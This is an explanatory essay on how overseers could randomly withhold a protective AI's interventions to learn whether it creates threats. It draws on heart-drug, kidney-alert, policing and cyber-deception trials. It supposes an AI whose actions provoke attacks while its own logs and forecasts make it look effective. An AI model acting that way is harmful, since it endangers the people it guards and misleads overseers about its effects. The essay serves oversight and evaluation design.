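# Randomized withholding of a protective AI's interventions to test whether they create threats

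## What is being tested, and why can't the AI's own records settle it?

A protective AI has authority to act against threats on people's behalf, for example by blocking a cyberattack or stopping a laboratory from making a dangerous virus. Its actions could also create some of the threats it reports, which would not otherwise have arisen. Randomized withholding tests for this. The AI's overseers choose at random where to withhold protective actions that the AI would otherwise have taken, then count the attacks and accidents that follow with and without protection. If the AI creates more threats than it prevents, the places without protection should turn out safer.

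Nobody has built a protective AI with large-scale powers, and nobody appears to have published a protocol for such a trial. The reasoning therefore has to draw on medicine, military history and computer security, where people have faced parts of the same problem.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gave an early and unusually full description of such a system. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connect to worldwide surveillance and control a massive number of robots. It would hold off the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, until people knew how to bring it about safely. Its preset goals would include preventing the development of technologies that threatened its work, and ceding control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel's academic article *Should Humanity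 Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) presents the Nanny as a defence against the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A summary on the discussion forum LessWrong gives the main objection, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel accepted that the project carried risks and thought it "important to get a feel for its realities before giving it too much power", but how to do that remained an open question.

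### How protection could create threats

Provocation is the most familiar way that protective action can create threats. Public Safety Canada lists retaliatory strikes, such as the 1986 American attack on Libya, among the measures that significantly increased terrorist attacks in the short run.

A defence can prompt attacks even from adversaries with no grievance, by revealing an existing weakness. In November 2026 Google described an AI system that compares website software before and after a published security fix, works out which flaw the fix repaired, and attacks sites that have not yet installed it. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that the system did this without human direction.

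Protection can also move a threat elsewhere. In a US National Science Foundation article, terrorism researcher Todd Sandler says that when airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but hostage-taking rose in places with weaker protection. People in those places faced a new threat, even if the world as a whole did not.

People may take more risks because they feel safe. For example, if a port's protective AI has stopped every intrusion for two years, the managers might let the night guards go and connect the crane controls to the internet. The port would then be a much easier target for the next intruder.

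Finally, a warning can bring about what it predicts. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), defines such a prophecy as an initially false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of Merton's examples, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and all try to withdraw their money. Another example is closer to the case of a protective AI. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, so each arms against the other's "defensive" moves, and the stockpiles help to produce the war.

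Predictions can also make themselves false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that names the fastest route out of a concert, and so many drivers take that route that it jams. Ideally, a protective AI's predictions make themselves false too. It forecasts an attack, someone acts on the forecast, and the attack doesn't happen.

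Protective work can do harm without creating a threat in any of these ways. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times, links a small part of this disruption to defensive work. AI had helped to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the urgent repairs caused some limited outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this had happened at the NSA, but the agency cited routine maintenance. Officials found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. A repair that knocks out a network counts among the harms of protection, but the harm is accidental and no attacker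 did anything new because of it.

### A running example

Suppose a protective AI guards the power, water and communications of 200 regions against attack. The invented figures below show what would happen without protection, and what would happen if protection doubled every rate.

| Severity of attack | Per region per year, without protection | All 200 regions per year, without protection | All 200 regions per year, if protection doubles the rate |
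|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Serious | 0.1 | 20 | 40 |
| Catastrophic | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The unit of observation is the region-year, meaning one region observed for one year. Without protection, a catastrophe occurs once per thousand region-years, or once every five years across all 200 regions. If protection doubles the rate, one occurs every two and a half years.

The question is whether the doubling is real as a net effect, meaning threats created minus threats prevented. Suppose a region would have 10 minor attacks without the AI. If the AI prevents 5 of them and provokes 15 others, the region has 20. Comparing attacks with protection on and off would reveal the 10 extra attacks, but separating the 15 provoked from the 5 prevented takes further measurement.

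Once the AI is at work in every region, nobody can see the columns for life without protection. The overseers have only its logs.

### Why the logs cannot answer

A competent protective AI acts where danger is already high, so its actions and the attacks will occur in the same places whether or not the actions cause the attacks. Suppose the AI acts in 100 of the regions and stays idle in the other 100. The logs show 20 minor attacks a year in each region where it acted and 10 in each region where it did not. Perhaps every region would have had 10 attacks a year without the AI, and its actions doubled the number. Or perhaps the AI correctly picked out 100 regions that would have had 40, and its actions halved the number. The logs would be identical in both cases, and another ten years of them would not show which explanation is right.

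The usual remedy is to compare regions where the AI acted with equally dangerous regions where it did not. This comparison is impossible if the AI acts whenever its forecast of danger passes a fixed level, because it then protects every region above that level and none below it.

Threats that never arrive are just as hard to interpret. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use the example of a hospital model that flags patients who are likely to be readmitted. Staff follow up with a flagged patient, who then stays well, either because the follow-up worked or because the patient was never going to come back. A protective AI's list of "attacks averted" would mix successes with false alarms in the same way, and once the AI has acted, no one can check its forecast of what would have happened otherwise.

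Accurate forecasts may not show that the AI understands the danger, because acting on a forecast can help make it come true. Merton noted that the prophet will then point to events as proof of having been right all along. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out when this causes harm in medicine. In its hypothetical case, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before.

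They also prove that if a model is calibrated before people start acting on it and stays calibrated afterwards, then either their decisions did not change or they changed only where treatment makes no difference. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 30% risk, 30% turn out badly, and likewise for every other figure. If a protective AI's forecasts of attack stayed perfectly calibrated after it began acting on them, that would therefore suggest its actions were having no effect, good or bad.

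Records from before the AI was switched on would help somewhat. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, suppose nobody received treatment before the model was introduced and only high-risk cases receive it afterwards. The treatment did harm if the model then distinguishes bad outcomes from good ones better than before, and did good if it distinguishes them less well. Overseers could try the same reasoning on a protective AI, but it holds only if nothing else changed in the meantime, and van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies and general trends spoil before-and-after comparisons.

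TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) reports that Google counted an average of 18 software flaws a month under active attack in 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. If a protective AI had started work in January 2026, its start would have coincided with this rise of about 70%, whether or not the AI contributed to it.

More monitoring also produces more reports. Microsoft's November 2026 security release addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The same article quotes a security researcher who attributes most of this year's growth in published flaws to AI. Better searching can produce a jump like that without the software becoming twenty times worse. A rise in reported threats that comes from looking harder is a detection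 artefact. In the running example, new sensors could raise the recorded number of minor attacks from 10 to 20 per region even if the actual number stayed the same, and the records would look as if attacks had doubled. Catastrophes are much harder to overlook, so the artefact will be worst for minor attacks, which are the only ones frequent enough to count easily.

### What random assignment adds

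In a randomized trial, the overseers divide the 200 regions by lot into two groups, called arms. The AI protects one arm as usual. In the other, the control, the overseers withhold its actions to see what happens without them. A region's danger cannot influence the draw. With 100 regions in each arm, the two will probably be similar in average danger, including in ways nobody thought to measure, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to leave.

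The two explanations that fit the logs lead to different results in the control arm. About half of the 100 regions in which the AI would act fall into each arm. The protected arm averages 15 minor attacks per region under either explanation, because half the regions have 20 and half have 10. If the AI had been doubling the attacks, the control regions average 10. If it had been halving them in the dangerous regions, the control regions average 25, because half of them now have the full 40. Nobody has to decide which of the attacks that never came were real, since the control arm shows how many arrive when the AI does not act.

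Randomization does not remove the detection artefact. If switching off protection also switches off the AI's sensors, the control arm will show fewer attacks, and the AI will appear to create threats even if it doesn't. Both arms need the same monitoring, and it has to stay on throughout.

Something close to this experiment happened by accident during the Vietnam War. An American computer program combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 to 5 for each hamlet, and the Air Force used the score as one guide to bombing. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, noticed that the program rounded the score to a whole number. Hamlets at 3.49 and 3.51 were practically alike, but planners saw a 3 and a 4 and were more likely to bomb the first. VoxEU's *Nation building through foreign intervention*, a shorter account of the study, adds that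 the planners never saw the unrounded scores.

Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the rounding points and found that bombing strengthened the insurgency. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points (the average chance was 38%) and the chance of an insurgent attack by 9 points. The worse security then entered the next quarter's score and made further bombing more likely. In a 1969 pilot, the program computed the scores but nobody sent them out, and hamlets on either side of the rounding points did not diverge.

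A trial of a protective AI would look for that loop, in which a danger score prompts an action that raises the next danger score. The size of the bombing effect can't be applied to such an AI. Bombs that fell near villages killed civilians and gave their relatives a reason to fight, whereas an AI that blocks malicious network traffic may anger nobody. The direction of the effect varies even among military cases. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya in which shelled villages had substantially fewer insurgent attacks afterwards.

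Dell and Querubin write that bombing places entirely at random would have been unethical and impossible, and also uninformative because armies aim force where they expect it to work. The useful comparison is between places that were all candidates for the same action. Randomized withholding makes this kind of comparison, since the lottery covers only actions that the AI was already going to take.

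## Has withholding protection ever shown that it was doing harm?

Withholding protection has revealed harm at least once, in a trial of heart drugs that investigators stopped early in 1989. Patients who stayed on the drugs died two and a half times as often as those switched to a placebo. Trials of hospital alerts, military patrols and arrests have given weaker signs that protection did harm. The best-known experiment in removing protection, a test of police patrols in Kansas City in the 1970s, found almost no difference, but the police never fully withdrew the patrols.

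These five trials can't show how often protection backfires, because they are not a random sample of protective measures. Several are well known because their results surprised people.

### A warning sign that vanished while deaths rose

Some heart attack survivors keep having extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, and they are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would keep patients alive.

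Every patient first tried the drugs openly. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people entered this stage, and a drug suppressed the extra beats of 1,727 of them. The trial then randomly assigned only these 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists it as double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the staff treating them knew who had which. Unlike control patients in most drug trials, those in CAST had already taken a drug that visibly worked and then lost it, which brings the trial close to randomized withholding.

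Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times the rate on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.6 to 4.5. About 22 of the treated patients would have died at the placebo rate, so the drugs probably killed around 34 people. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo.

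The result surprised the field. Pratt and Moye point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia (a disturbed heart rhythm) to begin with. The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, and changed the rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They also stopped that part early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

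A doctor who gave these drugs to every suitable patient would have had little chance of noticing the harm. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after one year, compared with 95% on placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 20 patients would lose two in a year instead of one, and could easily blame both deaths on the heart attacks that all 20 had recently had. The drugs also caused the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests together were 3.6 times as common on the drugs as on placebo. Each one would have looked like a reason to treat the next patient sooner or with a higher dose. The heart recordings would have been reassuring, since the extra beats had gone.

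Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with patients who didn't would not have helped much either. People whose extra beats are easy to suppress may have healthier hearts to begin with, in which case they would live longer whatever the drug did. CAST avoided this problem by randomizing only responders, so both arms contained the same kind of patient.

The extra heartbeats are a precursor event, a frequent and minor event thought to indicate the risk of a rare, severe one. In the running example, the precursors would be minor attacks. If a protective AI cut them from 10 to 5 per region, its overseers might assume it had halved the risk of catastrophe. In CAST, the drugs had reduced the extra heartbeats in every patient who entered the lottery, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Precursors may still be useful, but a fall in minor attacks would not by itself show that a protective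 AI was making anyone safer.

### More deaths in two hospitals out of six

The protection in the kidney-alert trial worked more like a protective AI, because it was software that detected a danger and warned people about it. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It produces no symptoms and hospital staff often miss it, so many hospitals have installed automatic alerts. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals.

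A program scanned patients' records and randomly assigned each patient it detected with kidney injury to one of two arms. In the alert arm, a warning popped up when doctors or other staff who could order treatment opened the record. In the other arm, the program logged a "silent" alert that nobody saw. Only the warning differed, because detection worked the same way in both arms, as it would have to in a trial of a protective AI.

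Across all six hospitals, the alerts made no difference. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients in the alert arm and 20.9% in the silent arm had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. In the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 59 patients in the alert arm died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the silent arm (8.6%). In the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly lower with alerts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

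Wilson and colleagues had planned to look at each hospital separately, but they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. If researchers try enough ways of dividing their data, one of them will usually produce a striking difference. But a gap this large would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.003), and much of it remained after they adjusted for differences in the patients' health at the start. They also checked records from two years before the trial, when 8.6% of kidney-injury patients in the non-teaching hospitals died within two weeks. The silent arm had the same death rate, so the unusual rate was the one among patients with alerts.

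Wilson and colleagues could not explain the difference in deaths. Staff who saw alerts ordered slightly more intravenous fluid, which can be dangerous in excess, but this did not account for the deaths. Neither did medication, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts. The researchers suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important work or led them to act unnecessarily. They treat the result as a hypothesis for others to test, which seems right because the difference rests on 92 deaths and has no known mechanism.

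Later evidence has not settled the question. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, though fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse. The results seem to have depended a good deal on how researchers tested the alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a later trial, lists ten earlier studies without random assignment, seven of which reported that patients did better with alerts. The three earlier randomized trials had less favourable results, and two of them found signs of harm in some groups of patients. Hospitals that relied on the non-randomized studies would have had good reason to install the alerts, with nothing to suggest a problem.

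The safety checks during the trial could also have missed the problem. An independent board reviewed the data four times, but only for all the hospitals combined. The two non-teaching hospitals had only 13% of the patients, so even a large rise in deaths there would barely have changed the total. A protective AI could likewise help in regions where skilled people handle its warnings and do harm elsewhere, with an average effect near zero.

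### Harm that arrived late

Unlike kidneys, criminals and violent partners can retaliate or otherwise react to what protectors do. Two trials of law enforcement involved such people, and in both, the apparent harm came after the protective action had ended.

In 2019 the Colombian army was patrolling neighbourhoods that city and military officials had chosen in two high-crime districts of Cali. Blair and Weintraub randomly chose which blocks in those neighbourhoods the soldiers would visit (*Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, 2023). Of 1,255 blocks, 214 received patrols. Another 765 were next to a patrolled block, and the researchers analysed these separately in case crime moved there. The remaining 275 or so were controls. Groups of six to eight soldiers visited each assigned block about every six days, on weekday evenings, for seven weeks. The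 visits averaged 11 minutes.

The patrols had no detectable effect on crime while they lasted. The estimated difference was 0.003 crimes per block, and the trial was large enough to detect even small changes. In the six weeks after the soldiers left, the patrolled blocks averaged 0.110 more crimes than the control blocks, which averaged 0.160. That is 69% more, or about 24 extra crimes across the 214 blocks.

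How much to trust the rise depends on which of two calculations one prefers. Both produce a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the patrols had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The standard formula gives 0.029. Blair and Weintraub also ran a randomization test, because the draw for one block also determined whether its neighbours counted as adjacent or control, and statisticians disagree about how the standard formula should allow for such links. In this test, a computer repeats the lottery many times while leaving the crimes where they were, and counts how often an imaginary assignment produces a gap at least as large as the real one. That happened 13.6% of the time, or about one time in seven, so this more cautious calculation gives a p-value of 0.136.

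The rise could also have been in reporting rather than in crime. Residents who had seen soldiers in their street might have decided that it was dangerous and watched more closely. After the patrols, people on the patrolled blocks did say they had witnessed more crime. Blair and Weintraub therefore compared the types of crime residents said they had seen with the types that increased in the police data. If extra vigilance explained the official figures, the two should have matched, but they mostly didn't. Residents said they had seen more killings, drug dealing and illegal weapons, while the official increase was in offences such as theft and armed robbery.

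This makes vigilance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, and Blair and Weintraub acknowledge that officials might have reclassified some crimes after witnesses reported them. Their survey is another reason for doubt, because it found no increase in the number of residents who said someone in their household had been a victim of crime. They suggest that too few of the people they happened to interview had been victims recently for a rise to show up.

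The timing matters for trial design, even if the rise was due to chance. Suppose overseers switched a protective AI on and off in alternate months, and its actions provoked attacks that took a month to arrive. The extra attacks would all fall in the months without protection, so the AI would appear to be preventing attacks that it had caused.

In Milwaukee, the harm may have taken decades to appear. In 1987 and 1988, police there chose at random whether to arrest suspects in minor domestic assaults or warn them and leave. An officer at the scene telephoned the researchers, who opened a sealed envelope and read out the instruction. Police followed it in 98% of cases. They arrested about two-thirds of the suspects and warned the rest. According to Time, prosecutors pursued fewer than 5% of the suspects.

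The arrests were supposed to prevent further violence. An earlier experiment in Minneapolis had found that they did, and over half of US states passed laws requiring arrest in such cases. Several trials, including the one in Milwaukee, repeated the test with mixed results. Arrest reduced repeat violence by suspects who had jobs, but in some cities, including Milwaukee, it doubled repeat offending among the unemployed. The combined data from six trials showed a small average benefit. Arrest seems to have prevented some assaults and provoked others, and reporting only the net effect would have hidden both.

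The long-term follow-up looked at a different outcome, whether the victims had died. According to a University of Cambridge statement, Lawrence Sherman, who had led the original experiment, and Heather Harris searched state and national records in 2012 and 2013 for the names of all 1,125 victims. They found that 91 had died, 70 in the arrest group and 21 in the warning group. The arrest group was about twice as large, so the death rates were 9.3% and 5.7%, making the rate 64% higher in the arrest group. Only three of the deaths were murders, and the murder rate was the same in both groups. Most of the rest were from heart disease and other illnesses. Sherman and Harris suspect that the stress of a partner's arrest damaged the victims' health, but they could not check because nobody had interviewed the victims since the first months after the assaults.

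This is weaker evidence than the heart-drug deaths. The confidence interval for the increase in deaths ran from 2% to 163%. Despite the lottery, the two groups differed at the start, for example in how many of the partners had jobs, although adjusting for those differences made the estimate larger. Nobody had predicted the result. Sherman and Harris also made 22 comparisons between kinds of victim, and almost all of the increase was among Black victims, whose death rate nearly doubled. That may be an important finding about whom arrest harms, or it may partly result from making so many comparisons. A companion study, *Increased Homicide Victimization of Suspects Arrested for Domestic Assault* (Sherman and Harris, 2013), tracked the suspects' own deaths over the same 23 years.

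If the effect on victims is real, it shows how much a short trial can miss. The original researchers measured repeat violence over a period of months. People running a trial of a protective AI probably wouldn't wait 23 years or think to count heart disease.

### Kansas City and the patrols that never quite stopped

Police in Milwaukee followed the responses assigned by lottery almost perfectly. The Kansas City experiment shows what happens when police depart from their assignments. It is also the only one of the five trials in which an authority set out to remove an established protection from whole areas, as the overseers of a protective AI would have to do.

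*The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes a test of routine patrol, the practice of driving around in marked police cars between calls. The police department chose 15 beats (the areas it assigns cars to) with about 148,000 residents in all. A computer sorted them into five groups of three similar beats. Within each group, one beat lost its routine patrols, one kept the usual single car, and one had two to three times the usual patrol. Officers still answered calls in the beats without patrols.

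The first attempt began in July 1972. After about a month, the monitors saw that the police were not keeping to the plan. The division was short of officers, some officers broke the rules about where they could patrol, and those assigned to the beats without patrols were bored. The police chief suspended the experiment, added officers and retrained them. When it resumed in October, the revised guidelines emphasized the spirit of the project over unalterable rules. Officers from the unpatrolled beats could do more in the heavily patrolled ones, and any officer could act on a crime in progress anywhere.

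Even when officers obeyed, there were still police in the unpatrolled beats. Officers assigned to those beats drove along the boundaries or in neighbouring beats when they were free, and entered whenever somebody called. Helicopters, dog teams and tactical units operated as before. According to an evaluation note in the report, there was "occasional trespassing across experimental boundaries", but the police had maintained the conditions reasonably well.

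After a year the researchers reported no substantial effect on crime or on the public's fear of it. *Neighborhood*, a summary by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, lists the comparisons behind that conclusion. None of the 69 comparisons from a survey of crime victims showed a significant difference between types of beat, and only one of the 51 from police crime figures did. If patrol had no effect, we would expect two or three of those 51 to be significant by chance.

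The trial could have missed a moderate effect, because it had five beats in each arm and divided the crimes into many narrow categories. Police also entered the unpatrolled beats, which made the arms more alike and a missed effect more likely. Even so, for decades people took the result to mean that patrol does not prevent crime. The argument over the trial began almost at once, and Pate, Kelling and Brown (1975) replied point by point to an early critic, Larson, in *A response to "what happened to patrol operations in Kansas City?"*.

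Almost half a century later, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, found and reanalysed the original crime data. They left out the unpatrolled beats because of the breaches and compared the beats that had extra patrols with those that had the usual number. They also grouped crimes into broad categories to improve their chances of detecting an effect. They called the results "not unequivocal", but the results pointed to a modest reduction in crime where there was more patrol. The effect was about half the size of those in studies of hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on small, high-crime areas.

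A review of similar studies, *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, supports them. Extra patrol was associated with significantly less property and violent crime. Recorded drug and disorder offences rose slightly, possibly by chance. Police often discover those offences themselves, so the rise might partly reflect more detection.

The reanalysis can't show what happens when patrols stop, because it had to discard the beats where they were supposed to stop. Anyone who had abolished patrols because of the original report would have been relying on a withdrawal that never fully took place. Withdrawal could also be incomplete in a trial of a protective AI. If the AI kept sharing warnings with control regions, or if engineers there quietly copied its repairs from elsewhere, the two arms would look alike whether the AI was harmful or useful.

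### What carries over to a protective AI

The reason for having a control group in all five trials also applies to a trial of a protective AI, but the sizes of the effects don't, since the harm done by a drug that disturbs the heart can't be used to estimate how often a protective AI would provoke an attack. The trials also had three advantages that a trial of a protective AI would partly or wholly lack.

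These trials measured outcomes that happen often. The heart-drug investigators had enough evidence to stop after 78 deaths, less than two years after the first enrolment. In the running example, suppose half of the 200 regions have protection and it doubles the rate of attack. The trial would record 78 minor attacks in about ten days, but recording 78 catastrophes would take 260 years. Overseers would therefore have to rely on the minor attacks, even though the heart-drug trial is the clearest evidence that frequent minor events and rare severe ones don't always rise and fall together.

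Most of the trials also had many separate units. One patient's heart drug has no effect on another patient's heart, so each of the 1,455 people in that comparison added independent evidence. In Cali, the blocks were less independent because more than half of them were next to a patrolled one. Kansas City had only 15 beats. A protective AI might guard 200 regions, but if the same attackers can reach all of them, the regions would provide less evidence than 200 patients would.

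The greatest difference is in how much harm a trial could do. A patient in the wrong arm might die, but the harm to everyone else was limited and the investigators could stop. In Kansas City the researchers checked the crime figures every week and had agreed to suspend the trial if crime rose noticeably in a beat without patrols. That safeguard is workable for burglary because a few extra burglaries give warning of more to come and the city can recover from them. If a catastrophic attack cut off a region's power and water while its protection was off, the overseers could stop the trial the same day, but the loss they had meant to avoid would already have happened.

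## What must be switched off, and what must be measured?

A trial with one protected arm and one unprotected arm measures only the net effect, so an AI that creates many threats will still look good if it prevents more than it creates. To find the threats it creates, the overseers have to withhold different parts of its work in different arms and count more than one kind of event.

### What an on/off comparison leaves open

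Let e be the share of ordinary threats that protection prevents, and c the number of new threats that it creates per region per year. Then:

protected rate = (1 − e) × unprotected rate + c

Suppose a region would have 10 threats a year without protection. The AI prevents 60% of them (e = 0.6) and creates 3 others (c = 3). Four of the original threats remain, so the region has 7 in all. Protection is beneficial on balance, but the AI created 3 of the 7 threats. An AI that prevented as many without creating any would leave only 4.

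The overseers would see only the two rates, 10 and 7. Those figures also fit an AI that prevents 30% of threats and creates none, or one that prevents every ordinary threat and causes all 7 that remain. More regions would make the two rates more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

If the threat rate is higher under protection, and the overseers can rule out chance and a detection artefact, the AI must be creating threats, because prevention alone can't raise the rate. If there are 12 threats per region per year under protection and 10 without, the AI creates at least 2 of them, and more if it also prevents some. Equal rates mean only that it creates as many threats as it prevents, which could be none or many. A lower rate under protection means that it prevents more threats than it creates, but it may still create some.

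The same problem arises whenever researchers compare two groups. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where half the users click on something with the old design and half with the new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and put off the other half. Kallus proves that even unlimited data usually can't reveal the share of people harmed, but can put limits on it. Suppose 10% of unprotected regions and 7% of protected ones suffer a serious attack in a year. Kallus's formula puts the share of regions attacked only because they had protection between 0 and 7%.

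Dividing the regions into types can narrow that range. Suppose half the regions are ports, where protection cuts the share attacked from 16% to 4%, and half are inland, where protection raises it from 4% to 10%. The averages are still 10% without protection and 7% with it. But protection must have led to attacks on at least 6% of inland regions, which is 3% of all regions, so the range is now 3% to 7%. The overseers would have to choose the types before seeing the results.

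*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants by whether they would be rearrested with and without cash bail, the money that a court may require before releasing a defendant to await trial. "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested either way, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way. Bail would stop a new crime in the "preventable" cases and lead to one in the "backlash" cases. The backlash cases matter here because they correspond to the regions where a protective AI creates threats. Nobody can identify those regions for certain, because nobody can observe the same region both with and without protection in the same year.

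Researchers sometimes get round this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that the intervention never makes anyone worse off. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that this assumption makes it possible to calculate how many people benefit. But in a trial of a protective AI, the overseers want to find out whether the interventions make anyone worse off, so assuming monotonicity would presuppose the answer.

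### Withholding one part at a time

A protective AI watches for threats, warns people about them and acts against them. Each of these activities could create threats in its own way, and so could people's knowledge that the AI is there.

The best control is a watch-only arm. The AI keeps monitoring and records what it would have done, but it does not intervene or alert anyone in the region. The silent alerts in the kidney trial worked like this. Companies that block fraudulent payments face a similar problem, because once they block a payment they never learn whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how the payments company Stripe could add a little randomness to its system to estimate what would have happened without the blocking.

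That method can show whether the payments Stripe blocks are really fraudulent. It is less able to show whether a block drives the fraudster to try other stolen cards, because those attempts appear as separate payments. In a trial of a protective AI, the overseers would need to track everything that happened in a region afterwards, as well as the outcome of the attack that the AI let pass.

Further arms would add the other parts of the AI's work back in:

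| Comparison | What differs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only against watch-only | People in the region hear the AI's forecasts | Whether warnings bring about what they predict, or help people avert it |
| Warning and action against warning only | The AI also intervenes | Whether intervening provokes more attacks than it stops |
| Announced against hidden protection, for attackers | Attackers know that the region has protection | Whether visible defences deter attackers or attract them |
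| Announced against hidden protection, for residents | People in the region know that they have protection | Whether people take more risks because they feel safe |
| Stronger against weaker action | The AI disables an attacker's servers, for example, instead of only blocking the traffic | Whether provocation grows with the force of the response |

Suppose regions have 10 attacks a year in the watch-only arm, 12 with warnings only, and 7 with warnings and action. An on/off comparison would show only the fall from 10 to 7. The warnings-only arm shows that warnings alone add 2 attacks, perhaps because neighbouring regions hear them and arm themselves. Each comparison isolates one part of the AI's work but still gives a net effect, since some warnings may avert attacks while others cause them.

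An AI that acted without warning anyone might leave more than 5 attacks, because its actions may work only when people have been warned. To find out, the overseers would need another arm in which the AI acts but gives no warnings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a similar gap in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which gave judges a computer-generated risk score in some bail cases but not in others. No arm let the score decide alone, so it was harder for the researchers to estimate how well the score would do without a judge.

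The Dane County trial also shows how a warning-only arm can mislead. A program scored every defendant, and a lottery determined whether the judge saw the score. Liu and colleagues report that showing it had a negligible effect on judges' decisions overall and little effect on what defendants did afterwards. In a similar trial in Utah, Imai and colleagues found that judges often overruled the score. Judges imposed cash bail even though the score favoured release in 46% of all cases where they saw it, compared with 53% of all cases where they didn't. If officials ignored a protective AI's warnings, the warnings would look harmless even if they would do harm when people took them seriously. The overseers should therefore record what people did after each warning.

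An experiment with real attackers compared announced and hidden protection, though the company they attacked was simulated. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the behaviour of 123 professional security testers who spent a day trying to break into a network of 50 computers. For some of them, the network also contained 50 decoys, fake machines that looked real in a scan but that nobody could break into. The researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any.

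| | Average number of successful break-ins reported |
|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 8.4 |
| No decoys, told there might be deception | 4.8 |
| Decoys, not told | 2.3 |
| Decoys, told there might be deception | 1.9 |

The decoys made a statistically significant difference. The drop from 8.4 to 4.8 suggests that even a false announcement might protect a network, but the drop could be due to chance.

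Attackers who were told that there might be deception also touched a decoy sooner, after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't told. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the informed attackers went looking for deception. The experiment can't show whether visible protection deters or provokes attacks, because its participants were hired to attack and couldn't decide to leave the network alone. A trial of a protective AI would have to find that out from attackers who could choose their targets.

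### Keeping detection on, and in other hands

Detection has to stay on in every arm, as it did in the kidney trial, and the count of threats can't depend on records that the interventions change. Wilson and colleagues found that staff entered the kidney injury on the patient's problem list in 70% of cases with an alert and 63% without one, although every patient in both arms had the injury. Counting those entries would have made it look as if the alerts caused kidney injuries.

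Even identical monitoring may not be enough, because protection can make some threats easier to detect. This difficulty arose in a trial that gave 18,882 men either finasteride, a drug meant to prevent prostate cancer, or a placebo. The researchers worked hard to look equally closely for cancer in both arms. According to *Associations Between Polymorphisms in Genes Related to Oxidative Stress and DNA Repair*, all the men had yearly tests, and those with abnormal results were advised to have a biopsy. After seven years, the researchers recommended a biopsy to everyone not already diagnosed with cancer. Two pathologists, one at a central laboratory, reviewed each sample, and a referee settled any disagreement.

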